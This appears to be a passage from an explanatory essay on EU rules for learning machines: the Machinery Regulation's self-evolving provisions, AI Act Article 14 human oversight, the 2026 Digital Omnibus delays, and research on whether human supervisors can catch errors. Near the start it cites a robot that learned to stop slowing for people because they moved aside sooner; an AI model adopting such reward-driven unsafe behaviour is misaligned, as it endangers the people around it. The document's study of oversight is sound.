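Under the regulation, a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" if learning can change how it acts. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.

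These rules would prohibit the robot that learned not to slow down for people because they stepped aside sooner when it didn't. Its maker would have to make the rule for slowing down permanent before sale and let the robot learn only things that cannot weaken that rule, such as which lift is quickest in the morning.

A self-evolving machine must also record how its safety software makes decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. The records serve only to prove compliance when a national authority asks for them. This regulation does not give a patient injured in a collision, or a nurse whom the hospital blames for it, the right to see them.

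#### Who checks the machine

Makers of most machines assess their own products, declare that they comply and attach the CE mark. The regulation lists the exceptions in two groups. Makers of products in the first group must always use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. This group contains vehicle lifts for garages, a few other mechanical products, and safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. If a system with such behaviour is built into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system.

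The second group includes chainsaws, many woodworking machines and devices that detect people. Makers may assess these products themselves if they follow official European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

Finding its own way through a crowded hospital does not by itself put a robot in either group. Its maker can certify it without outside help, while the maker of a garage lift cannot. This difference makes more sense if the law is based on known hazards rather than autonomy, since a car that falls off a lift can kill the mechanic underneath.

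Whether a robot needs outside assessment can therefore depend on what "self-evolving" means. A robot might use a neural network that was trained at the factory to recognise people and has not changed since. The everyday meaning of the term suggests a machine that keeps changing after sale, so this network would not require outside assessment. A broader reading would include it, because nobody wrote its rules for recognising people and nobody can check them line by line. The broader reading seems better for safety, since a fixed network can also miss a pair of crutches.

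Manufacturers complained that nobody had settled the meaning. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked to delay the outside assessment of learning systems by at least 24 months, but dropped this request in March 2026 without giving reasons. They still asked for more time on cybersecurity, and estimated that compliance would cost over a million euros for each basic machine design. The European Trade Union Confederation had opposed any delay, arguing that machines with AI in a safety function were considered high-risk for good reason.

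The Commission did not foresee a delay either, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In April 2026, experts were still checking about 670 existing standards against the new requirements and expected gaps on AI and cybersecurity. The official guide to the regulation was unfinished and will not be binding. Some makers who hoped to assess their own products may need a notified body instead because the right standard is not ready.

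### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and its Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. Take a surgical robot that uses AI to plan where to cut a patient's bone. Its maker has to supply it in such a way that the surgeon can do five things:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. She might need to know that its makers tested it on few patients with an earlier implant.
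2. Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The software could, for example, ask for her own plan before it displays the robot's.
3. Interpret its output correctly. She has to know whether a shaded area on the screen means diseased bone or a poor scan.
4. Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She can reject the plan and make her own.
5. Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state. For a saw halfway through a bone, that may mean withdrawing the blade.

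Under the Act, the maker has to build in the necessary controls or tell the hospital which measures to take. The hospital has to choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system. The measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, but the Act has no numbered scale for autonomy.

The second of the five duties is the weakest, because research on complacency suggests that a supervisor can know that people trust machines too much and still trust them too much herself. The fifth is much easier to check, because an inspector can press the stop button and see whether the machine stops.

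### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended both laws through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, chiefly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready:

| Rules | Original date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
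| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | None planned | By 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of an annex to the Act. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, lawmakers have to write those duties into the laws for each industry. Article 14 will therefore apply directly to the surgical robot from August 2028, but not to the safety systems of the robot in the corridor.

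The Commission must fill the gap by adding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the Act.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the result "a two-year limbo". In its example, a forklift's AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time but has no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

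The criticism is partly right. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the Act's duties on training data, bias and quality management, and its provisions on self-evolving machines do not fill that gap. But even without the Omnibus, the Act's duties for such products would not have started until August 2027, so workers lose one year of protection if the Commission meets its deadline. If the Commission is late, they could lose more, because the Act's duties would no longer apply in the meantime.

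The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist the user, improve performance or add convenience do not count. Social Europe warns that further narrowing could exclude AI-supported braking. Under the current wording, a system meant to prevent collisions should still be covered. The greater risk is that its maker describes it as a convenience feature, much as carmakers can understate a system's level of automation by calling it Level 2.

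### What the corridor robot's maker must show

Suppose a company puts a new delivery robot on the EU market in February 2027. The robot does not need a type approval of the kind that a car does. The company writes a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, but an authority can later demand the file, and it has to show that:

- the risk assessment covers foreseeable misuse, such as a child climbing onto the robot, as well as normal deliveries;
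- the robot reliably detects people, domestic animals and obstacles that matter for safety;
- it prevents dangerous contact and takes account of the stress that sharing a corridor with it may cause;
- the remote supervisor gets the alerts and the view she needs, and the robot cannot run without the supervisory function;
- the robot does not become dangerous when it loses power or its network connection, and a stop command always works;
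- its makers have protected the safety software against tampering, and it keeps a log of interventions and software updates for five years.

If a robot's safety functions are self-evolving, the company must also use a notified body and show that learning cannot make the robot exceed its limits. Where relevant, such a robot must inform its operators of what it is going to do and why. The staff at the hospital in Tampere wanted much the same from their robot. But the regulation defines operators as people who work with the machine, for instance by running, cleaning or repairing it, so a maker could meet this duty with a message on a nurse's screen, even if a patient in the corridor never sees it.

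The regulation does not specify how close the robot may come to her. The maker can look for figures in standards, although the main ISO standard for industrial robots does not cover this machine. The one-metre rule would remain the hospital's own choice.

If a robot knocks over a patient, the accident probably won't count towards stricter rules, although it may if the robot knocks over a hospital porter. The European Commission uses accident evidence to revise the list of machines that need outside assessment, and the study it ordered for this purpose relies mainly on accidents at work. The researchers tried to include other injuries but could not combine the databases.

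### Can people do what the law requires?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from the algorithm, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable and shifting the blame for errors to the people supposed to catch them.

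Green therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence. His examples concern decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. If anything, his objection is stronger for robots, because a person supervising a robot in a corridor has far less time to think than a judge does.

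Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it requires the maker to enable supervisors to oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It does not require supervisors to catch every error, and other articles require the system itself to be accurate and robust. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that supervisors may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes treating them with the same suspicion as other people in power, by limiting their mandates, requiring them to give reasons for their decisions and making them subject to outside checks.

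These answers address the charge that the law demands the impossible, but not Green's point about evidence. A maker could give the surgeon a manual, a clear screen and a stop button without anyone knowing whether she notices a bad plan. Standards could fix this, and the European standards bodies have drafted one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It would be most useful if it required companies to measure how supervisors perform.

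For example, a robot maker could stage 200 faults during ordinary hospital shifts. Suppose supervisors stopped the robot in time in 140 of them, or 70 percent. At that rate, if a robot got into ten dangerous situations a year, supervisors would fail to stop it in time in about three, and the maker would have to show that the robot was safe enough in those.

The Machinery Regulation relies less on the supervisor than Article 14 does. It requires makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", and the robot has to protect people whatever the supervisor does, so if she falls asleep, the main result should be a late blood sample. When the Commission adds the oversight duties to the regulation by 2028, it could weaken this protection by letting makers rely on an attentive supervisor instead of a better sensor.
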